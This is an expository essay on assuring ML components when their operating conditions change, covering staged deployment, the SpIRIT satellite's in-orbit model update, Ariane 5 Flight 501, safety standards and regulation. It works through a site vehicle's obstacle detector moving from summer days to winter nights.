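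Suppose a faulty version of the site vehicle would hit something once in 100 nights on average. If the firm deploys 50 vehicles at once, it can expect 15 collisions in 30 nights. With one vehicle it can expect 0.3, but there is a 74% chance that the vehicle has no collision in that time and the fault stays hidden. The firm therefore needs to know how much larger the next stage can safely be.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate this from one prior belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, they assume the worst possible failure rate, which is low enough for the system to survive the pilot but high enough to cause an accident later. Suppose the prior belief is 90% and the next stage involves five times as much operation as the pilot. At the worst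 failure rate, a faulty system has about a 70% chance of surviving the pilot and a 12% chance of surviving both stages. The chance of an accident in the next stage is therefore at most

10% × (70% − 12%) ÷ (90% + 10% × 70%) ≈ 6%.

To bring this down to 5%, the prior belief would have to be about 92%. Most of the confidence in a much larger stage comes from what the owner already knew, so the method can't make a doubtful system trustworthy.

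A growing fleet uses up its allowance quickly. In one example, five vehicles work for two years (120 vehicle-months) without an accident, which justifies another 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If the owner adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 will last about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year extends this to about 15 months. The allowance also grows as long as the fleet has no accidents, so the owner can adjust how fast the fleet grows to keep the risk within a chosen limit.

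Bishop and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the system may be fault-free in vehicles that do limited tasks in a protected place, such as heavy trucks in a mine, but not in cars on public roads. For the site vehicle, this assumption can apply only to the whole system and its safeguards, because the detector certainly misses some obstacles. The calculation also assumes that the work stays the same. If the pilot takes place only on dry nights, it provides no evidence about snow, however many vehicles take part.

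In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept more uncertainty at release. They observe that traditional safety engineering expects the first production unit to be safe enough without later changes, and they doubt that tests can establish this for machine-learning systems. They would allow release if the expected safety is acceptable and the owner can rely on feedback from operation to reduce the uncertainty quickly. The objection is that other road users bear the risk while the owner is still learning. Small early stages expose fewer people but don't remove this objection.

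### A model updated in orbit

New labels are often the hardest data to get, as the operators of SpIRIT, a small Australian research satellite, found. In *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (2026), Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues describe updating a model that sorts photographs of the Earth into cloudy and clear. Before launch, they had trained it on 76,800 image tiles from Sentinel-2, a different satellite. SpIRIT's camera, light and viewing angle all differed from those in the training data. On 128 photographs from SpIRIT's own cameras, the model recognised only 18.5% of the cloudy ones, and its AUROC was 0.555, hardly better than guessing.

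The satellite could send about 1 megabyte a day to Earth, and one full photograph was 6 or 7 megabytes. The team therefore labelled most photographs without seeing them. They used the time and place of each photograph to look up the cloud cover at 36 points around it in a historical weather database. If the average was above 20%, they labelled the photograph cloudy. When cloud cover varied too much between the points, a person looked at a small preview. The weather data supplied 101 of the labels and people supplied 27.

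The team first changed only the score at which the model reported cloud. This raised its accuracy on the 128 photographs from 42% to 57% but left the AUROC unchanged. They then chose the ten photographs on which the model and the weather data disagreed most, and sent only the labels for those ten to the satellite. Its onboard computer used them to retrain only the last layer of the network.

The model was right on 2 of 20 other photographs before the update and on 19 after it. Its AUROC on those 20 rose from 0.284 to 0.794. The team had planned to test the new version on all 118 photographs left over from training, but the satellite began to fail and they recovered only this one batch.

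Seventeen of the 20 photographs were cloudy, so a model that always answered "cloudy" would have got 17 right. The updated model recognised two of the three clear ones, but three photographs are too few to show how well it handles clear skies. The researchers' 95% intervals for the AUROC overlap, ranging from 0 to 0.77 before the update and from 0.41 to 1 after it. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because 16 of the 20 came from the weather data.

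The direction of the change is also surprising. All ten training photographs were clear, which would normally push a model towards answering "clear", but the number of photographs it called cloudy rose from 3 to 18. Without more results, it is hard to tell whether the model learned what clouds look like through the new camera or just moved towards the more common answer. The demonstration is good evidence that a team can update a model in orbit with very little data traffic, though it provides little evidence about how accurate the updated model was.

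### Retraining, fine-tuning and adapting without labels

SpIRIT's update was a small example of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Full retraining starts again with the old and new data together, so the new model is still trained on the old conditions, but it takes more computing power and the owner must have kept the old data. Bonham-Carter and colleagues planned to retrain their satellite's models on the ground throughout a year in orbit and send up only the parts of each model that had changed. They also planned to compare these models with others left unchanged after launch, to measure how much the updates help.

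Fine-tuning needs fewer new examples because the model keeps most of what it has learned. But the model can also forget, which means it gets worse at conditions missing from the new examples. Suppose the firm fine-tunes its second detector only on images of night rain. The miss rate in night rain falls from 10% to 4%, but in daylight it rises from 1% to 3%.

| Mix of daylight and night rain | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
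|---|---|---|
| Winter (60/40) | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Original test (95/5) | 1.45% | 3.05% |

The update helps in winter but more than doubles the miss rate when the original mix returns. Testing on winter images alone would not reveal this, so the firm needs its old test images even when they no longer represent its current work. The firm can reduce forgetting by mixing some old training images with the new ones. Changing only the last layer limits how much of the model can change, but it can still affect every answer because every answer passes through that layer. The SpIRIT team reported no test of the updated model on Sentinel-2 tiles, so the size of any loss of performance there is unknown.

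Adaptation without labels is the cheapest option. In one approach, the software adjusts the network's internal scaling to suit the brightness and contrast of the new images. In pseudo-labelling, the model labels new images itself and trains on its most confident answers. Both can help when the model is already mostly right. But if the detector confidently labels a person in the rain as a heap of sand, pseudo-labelling will reinforce the mistake. Neither method can detect that the site manager has changed the rule about barrier tape. In the SysNoise tests, a technique that adjusted networks during use made them more sensitive to a change of image decoder. Bonham-Carter and colleagues allow a model to propose labels for its successor, but a person reviews them before training.

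However the firm updates the detector, the new version needs its own test. A detector that adapts every night would meet only about 20 obstacles before it changed again. To collect 3,000 encounters for a single version, the firm has to leave it unchanged for 150 nights.

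## Should earlier training data be presumed insufficient?

If the firm has to leave its new detector unchanged for 150 nights before the evidence is complete, somebody has to decide what the vehicle may do in the meantime. A presumption is a rule for making such decisions when the evidence is incomplete.

### The rule

When an ML component enters a new phase of operation, anyone who wants to rely on its earlier training data must show that the data is still adequate. Until then, the data is presumed insufficient for the new phase.

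The rule determines who has to produce the evidence, without any prediction about what the evidence will show. A court that presumes a defendant innocent isn't estimating how likely he is to be innocent. Similarly, the firm's engineers may believe their detector will probably work in winter, but they still have to demonstrate it.

Testing the unchanged model on labelled data from the new phase can rebut the presumption. If the model does well enough, the earlier training data were adequate and it doesn't need retraining. Duke's Sepsis Watch passed such a test in Ohio. The presumption therefore mainly requires new test data, and requires new training data only if the model does poorly. Sometimes less testing is enough. If only the processor has changed, the firm can run the same images through the old and new processors, and if only the mix of conditions has changed, it can reweight its old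 results.

The old data is still useful under this rule. The summer images help a detector learn what a person looks like, and the firm needs them to check that a version retrained for winter hasn't become worse in daylight.

This leaves open which changes begin a new phase, how strong the evidence has to be, and whether the vehicle can work under restrictions while the firm collects that evidence. Most of the disagreement is about these details.

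### A rocket with its predecessor's software

The best-known precedent, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, involved no machine learning. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. They ran almost the same software as those on Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned each system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets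 would have common software. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change something that worked.

During flight, the alignment routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that each of the three either had a physical limit or a large safety margin.

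That was true of this number on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup, running identical software, had already failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

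The units had passed rigorous tests, which in some respects went beyond what Ariane 5 required. But no test used the new rocket's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. Engineers simulated the whole flight with software models in place of the real units, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

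The board also objected to the project's wider habit of considering software correct until it proved faulty. It argued instead that software "should be assumed to be faulty" until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. This goes further than the presumption about training data, because it applies to all software, whether new or reused. It is a precedent for where to place the burden of proof, but the board was not writing about data or learned models.

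Failures are harder to predict by inspection in a learned model than in the Ariane software. The limit of 32,767 followed from a line of code, so an engineer with the new trajectory could have calculated that the number would exceed it. Lions recommends identifying and checking every implicit assumption in the flight software. The obstacle detector has millions of adjustable numbers and no line of code about daylight. Its engineers can't look up where it will fail, so they have a stronger reason than the Ariane team had to test it under the new conditions.

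An AI system has to be tested on many more cases than the Ariane 5 software did. A single realistic simulation would have revealed the Ariane fault, because the same flight always triggers it. But a detector that misses one obstacle in 20 at night will usually pass a test with only one obstacle.

The Ariane unit stopped completely and reported an error, whereas a learned model usually loses some accuracy without reporting an error. A partly accurate detector may still be useful, which is a reason not to ban it, but its owner may not notice the decline for weeks.

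Flight 501 shows how an assumption of similarity can go wrong, but not how often it does. It is famous because it failed, and governments don't set up inquiries into reused software that works.

### Why the burden falls on the deployer

The construction firm knows how its engineers took the summer images, can record more, and decides when the driver stops riding along. A worker who crosses the vehicle's path has neither that knowledge nor that control. If the firm has to prove that the detector is safe at night, missing evidence counts against the firm. If the workers had to prove it unsafe instead, the firm would have a reason not to test it at night, because without tests there would be no evidence against it.

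Outsiders can take a long time to find the evidence themselves. The University of Michigan published its test of Epic's sepsis model three years after the model's release, and the team could run the test only because it had tens of thousands of its own patient records.

In that case, however, the evidence was split between Epic, which knew how it had trained the model, and the hospitals, which had the records needed to test it locally. If a hospital bore the whole burden, it would have to vouch for data it had never seen. It would be fairer for the supplier to disclose how it collected and labelled the data, and for the hospital to test the model on its own patients.

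There is also an argument from cost. Let p be the probability that the old data are inadequate, H the harm to expect if the firm goes ahead with inadequate data, and C the cost of a check, including the delay. If the check always gives the right answer, it is worth its cost when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

Suppose a winter test costs €20,000 and the average harm from using an inadequate detector for a winter, H, is €1 million. The test is then worthwhile if the probability that the detector is inadequate, p, is above 2%, so the firm should test even if it is 97% sure of its detector. H is large partly because the detector gives no warning when it fails. Even if the firm pays annotators to count errors, it needs about 11 nights to detect a tripling of the miss rate, and if nobody counts, the harm can continue all winter.

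The available figures suggest that p is often well above 2%. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's own accuracy figures for six of its tools with results elsewhere, and three of the tools lost more than 0.1 of AUROC. Six tools from one company are a small sample, and a loss of 0.1 doesn't necessarily make a tool unusable. But the three would have been hard to pick out in advance, since the appointment tool lost accuracy even though its outcome was clearly defined.

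People are also too ready to assume that two situations are alike, because they compare what they can see. The investigators in the fictional sepsis case at first overlooked the different monitors, and Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround because they believed they had fixed its cause. Presuming that earlier data is insufficient doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it means somebody has to list the differences and find evidence about each before relying on the similarity.

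### What the rule can cost

Salako and colleagues object to a strict version of the rule because it throws away good evidence. If "insufficient" means "worth nothing", a fleet with ten clean years is treated like an untried prototype at the start of each new phase. Their partial-credit method avoids this and is compatible with the presumption, since the old record becomes part of the evidence that rebuts it. The method doesn't help the site vehicle, however, because winter nights are clearly harder than summer days.

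Waiting for evidence can also be dangerous when the new system would be safer than current practice. Suppose a driver working alone misses 5% of obstacles in night rain. The second version of the detector misses 10% there, but the driver catches eight in ten of those, so together they miss 2%. Over 600 obstacles in night rain, the driver would miss 30 with the detector switched off, and the two together would miss 12. Both rates exceed the firm's limit of one in 200, but if the vehicle will operate in these conditions anyway, using the detector prevents 18 failures.

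The presumption means the firm can't rely on the detector, but in this case the firm can still switch it on if the driver watches the road as carefully as before. It is doubtful that drivers will do so. If the driver relaxed and caught only half of the detector's misses, the two together would miss 5%, the same as the driver alone. The firm would have to measure how the driver behaves with the detector on, which is itself a new phase.

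A test against the firm's own limit takes about 30 nights, so if the firm updates the detector every month and starts again each time, it will never finish testing. It might respond by refusing useful updates, including corrections of known faults. Taken literally, a rule that requires retesting after every change would also apply every night, because no two nights on a building site are the same.

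Some models do keep their accuracy in new settings, as Epic's deterioration tool did at other hospitals, but only tests revealed which ones. Large general-purpose models may have learned from so many places and conditions that few uses are new to them. This is a good reason to expect a test to go well, but even the large network BiT lost 34 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet.

The rule is impractical for broad models if it requires testing every new use beforehand, because people put the same language model to new uses every day. Weighing p and H against the effort of a check resolves most of these cases. When a tourist uses a model to translate a menu, H is so small that no formal check is worthwhile, however uncertain p is. H is large if a hospital uses the same model to translate instructions for a drug, so the burden of showing that the earlier training data is sufficient still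 applies there.

A firm may also try to avoid the rule by describing its system so broadly that nothing counts as a change. If the summer paperwork covers "construction sites in all weather", the firm can claim that winter is part of the original phase. Defining a phase by the conditions that the evidence covered prevents this. The summer trials took place in daylight, so work in the dark would count as a new phase.

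### How large does a change have to be?

For the rule to work, the firm has to decide which changes are significant before it knows which answer would suit it. Size alone is a poor criterion, because a tiny software change, such as reversing the sign of a steering angle, can make the detector monitor the wrong side of the picture.

A better criterion is whether the change could plausibly use up the remaining safety margin. In summer, with a driver on board, 0.2% of obstacles go unnoticed. The original detector's miss rate could rise from 2% to 5% before that share reached the firm's limit of 0.5%. Suppose the firm replaces the processor, and a comparison on recorded images shows that this adds at most 1 percentage point to the miss rate. The unnoticed share would then rise to at most 0.3%, which is still below the limit, so the firm wouldn't need to investigate further.

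The second version of the detector misses 4.6% of obstacles in winter, which leaves it far less margin. The same processor could raise its miss rate to 5.6% and the unnoticed share to 0.56%. The change of processor is therefore significant in one phase but not in another.

Small changes also add up. If each of 15 updates adds 0.2 percentage points to a miss rate of 2%, the rate rises to 5%, and an engineer who compares each version only with the one before may never object. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that the confidence gained from testing earlier variants of an algorithm "will inevitably degrade as more variants are produced". The firm can avoid part of the problem by comparing each update with the last version it tested fully.

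The Club also suggests testing every update on a fixed collection of situations, each with a minimum level of performance. This takes much less work than starting afresh and protects well against losses in common situations, but losses in rare ones are harder to catch. After an update, a system might detect more people in daylight but fewer in snow, and testers could miss the loss if the collection has only a few snowy images. The Club expects owners to use evidence to argue that the gain justifies the risk.

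An update can also invalidate what a system's operators have learned. After several updates or a change of camera, a driver may be watching for the wrong obstacles. The Club therefore advises owners to consider the combined effect of all updates since the operators were last trained.

### What standards and regulators require

Many standards and laws require a system's supplier or operator to show that it is safe. They can require this without presuming that earlier training data is insufficient, because that presumption concerns how much earlier evidence is worth after a change.

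According to the Safety Critical Systems Club's 2022 objectives, how much the testing of one variant counts for another depends on the situation. Earlier tests of a pre-trained network can provide considerable confidence if they closely match the intended domain, but may provide little if the differences are significant. The objectives make no presumption about whether the domains are similar.

The same edition says a safety argument should consider the effect of differences in numerical precision between the development and operational machines. But it says normal engineering processes can manage later changes to processors and supporting software. That seems optimistic, given that DenseNet-121 lost 19 points of accuracy in a routine conversion to 8 bits. A normal process would catch such a loss only if it compared the model's answers before and after the conversion.

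The next edition, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), still uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" in places, and users are expected to describe and justify their interpretations. A firm that calls training images taken in summer "suitable" for a system operating in winter would have to explain why.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) comes closer to presuming that earlier training data is insufficient. Its newly added sixth principle requires owners to maintain all the other principles through every change, reuse, re-deployment and re-purposing. An organisation that claims to follow the guidance must provide evidence that it has done so, monitor how the system's use changes, and analyse the effect on the system's safety evidence where necessary.

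The guidance still leaves open whether a change makes earlier data insufficient. A new use "could" require new or updated evidence, and owners "may" have to review whether they still conform. Owners must examine each change, but they don't have to treat the old data as insufficient before they have done so. The guidance also encourages using historical records as evidence, provided that the earlier use accurately reflects the intended one. Under its fifth principle, the confidence required is proportionate to the data's contribution to risk, which is a reasonable safeguard against endless retesting.

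The University of York guidance on training data is stricter in one respect, because it requires assurance that the training data sufficiently cover all operating scenarios in the defined operating environment. Once the firm adds winter nights to that environment, its summer images no longer meet the requirement, even if the detector does well in the dark. Under the presumption, a good enough test on winter nights would be enough to accept the summer images. AMLAS, a method for building the safety argument for an ML component, also ties safety claims to a particular system and its operating context, so a claim about summer trials can't simply be read as a claim about winter nights.

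For road vehicles, the main new text is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies it to an example. The process includes setting safety requirements for the AI system, as well as designing, verifying and validating it. The order of this work suggests that a vehicle maker adding night driving would start with the requirements and then check whether the old data satisfy them, although the specification does not state this as a presumption.

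The older standard IEC 61508 has the clearest restriction on past experience. An owner may argue that a component is "proven in use" because it has worked well elsewhere, but on the reading that Salako and colleagues criticise, this counts only for an identical system under identical conditions. That is stricter than the presumption, because experience with a similar system or similar conditions doesn't count even in part. However, the restriction applies to records of operation rather than training data, and engineers wrote it for conventional equipment and software.

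The European Union's AI Act has two relevant provisions for high-risk systems, though neither applies yet. The first requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. Adequacy therefore depends on the setting, much as it depends on purpose in Bokulich and Parker's account.

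The second requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified and that were assessed in advance don't count.

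A change of processor could therefore trigger a new assessment if it affected the system's compliance. But if the intended purpose already included work at night, the arrival of winter would not count as a modification, because nobody would have altered the system. The first provision would still apply, since the data should have covered winter from the start. The Act puts the main burden on the first assessment, where a broad intended purpose requires broad data. It relies on other duties, such as monitoring after release, to catch what the data missed.

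The US FDA, which regulates medical devices, handles frequent updates differently. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance on these plans is not binding, but the approach fits well with a presumption that earlier training data is insufficient, because the manufacturer still has to produce the evidence and both sides agree beforehand what evidence will be enough.

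For example, a supplier of scan-reading software might plan to add a new type of scanner only if the model reaches a stated accuracy on a stated number of labelled scans from it. Such a plan covers only changes that the supplier foresees and makes itself. If a hospital changes how it positions patients, the model's inputs may shift without triggering any step in the plan.

### The site vehicle's move to winter nights

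The construction firm can argue that on winter nights, with a driver on board, at most one obstacle in 200 will go unnoticed by both the driver and the original detector. As evidence, it has labelled 100 separate obstacles in recordings from winter nights and run the recordings through the onboard computer, which missed two. It has also compared the onboard computer with the workstation.

| What changed | Evidence the firm offers | Doubt left |
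|---|---|---|
| Darkness, rain and snow in place of summer daylight | The detector missed 2 of 100 obstacles on winter nights | The true miss rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, and no recording shows snow |
| 8-bit onboard computer | It disagreed with the workstation on 10 of 10,000 winter images | The recordings bypassed the live camera |
| Answers take 200 milliseconds instead of 40 | The braking rule allows for the metre the vehicle travels in that time | Nobody has timed the computer while other programs run |
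| The detector now triggers the brake | In night rain, the driver catches eight in ten of the detector's misses | The driver may watch less closely once the vehicle brakes by itself |

The summer score of 98% is not in the table because it doesn't resolve any of these doubts. The firm can still use it as a baseline when running the 4,000 summer test images on the onboard computer, to check that the conversion to 8 bits hasn't obviously reduced accuracy.

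The best estimate supports the claim. If the detector misses 2% of obstacles and the driver catches 80% of those, 0.4% go unnoticed, just within the limit of 0.5%. But if the true miss rate is 7%, 1.4% go unnoticed, almost three times the limit. The evidence doesn't settle whether the detector is adequate, so the decision depends on what the firm presumes. A manager who considered the detector good enough until proved otherwise would approve it, but if the firm presumes that earlier training data is insufficient, it can't rely on the detector yet.

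The firm doesn't have to stop work, however. It can time the computer under a full load, check the live camera, and then run a trial with a driver and a second person on board. The driver watches as if there were no detector, and the second person presses an emergency stop only when both the driver and the detector have failed. Each use of that stop counts as a failure. If there are no failures in 600 encounters, or about 30 nights, the firm can accept the claim for the kinds of weather that occurred in the trial. If it didn't snow during the trial, the vehicle stays in the yard on snowy nights. As a condition of use, the firm keeps checking a labelled sample of images after the trial.

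A system that is within the limit could easily fail this trial. With a true miss rate of 0.4%, which is within the limit, it has only about a 9% chance of getting through 600 encounters without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is about 55%. The firm would probably do better to retrain the detector on winter images first, then use the 30 nights to test a version that is further below the limit.

The firm would need a separate argument for removing the driver, and that argument fails before any trial begins. Without a driver, the detector could be allowed to miss at most 0.5% of obstacles, but the best estimate is that it misses 2%. The summer labels also conflict with the site manager's new rule about barrier tape. Training on more images labelled the old way would reinforce the wrong answer, so the firm has to relabel the summer images and retrain the detector before a trial is worth running.
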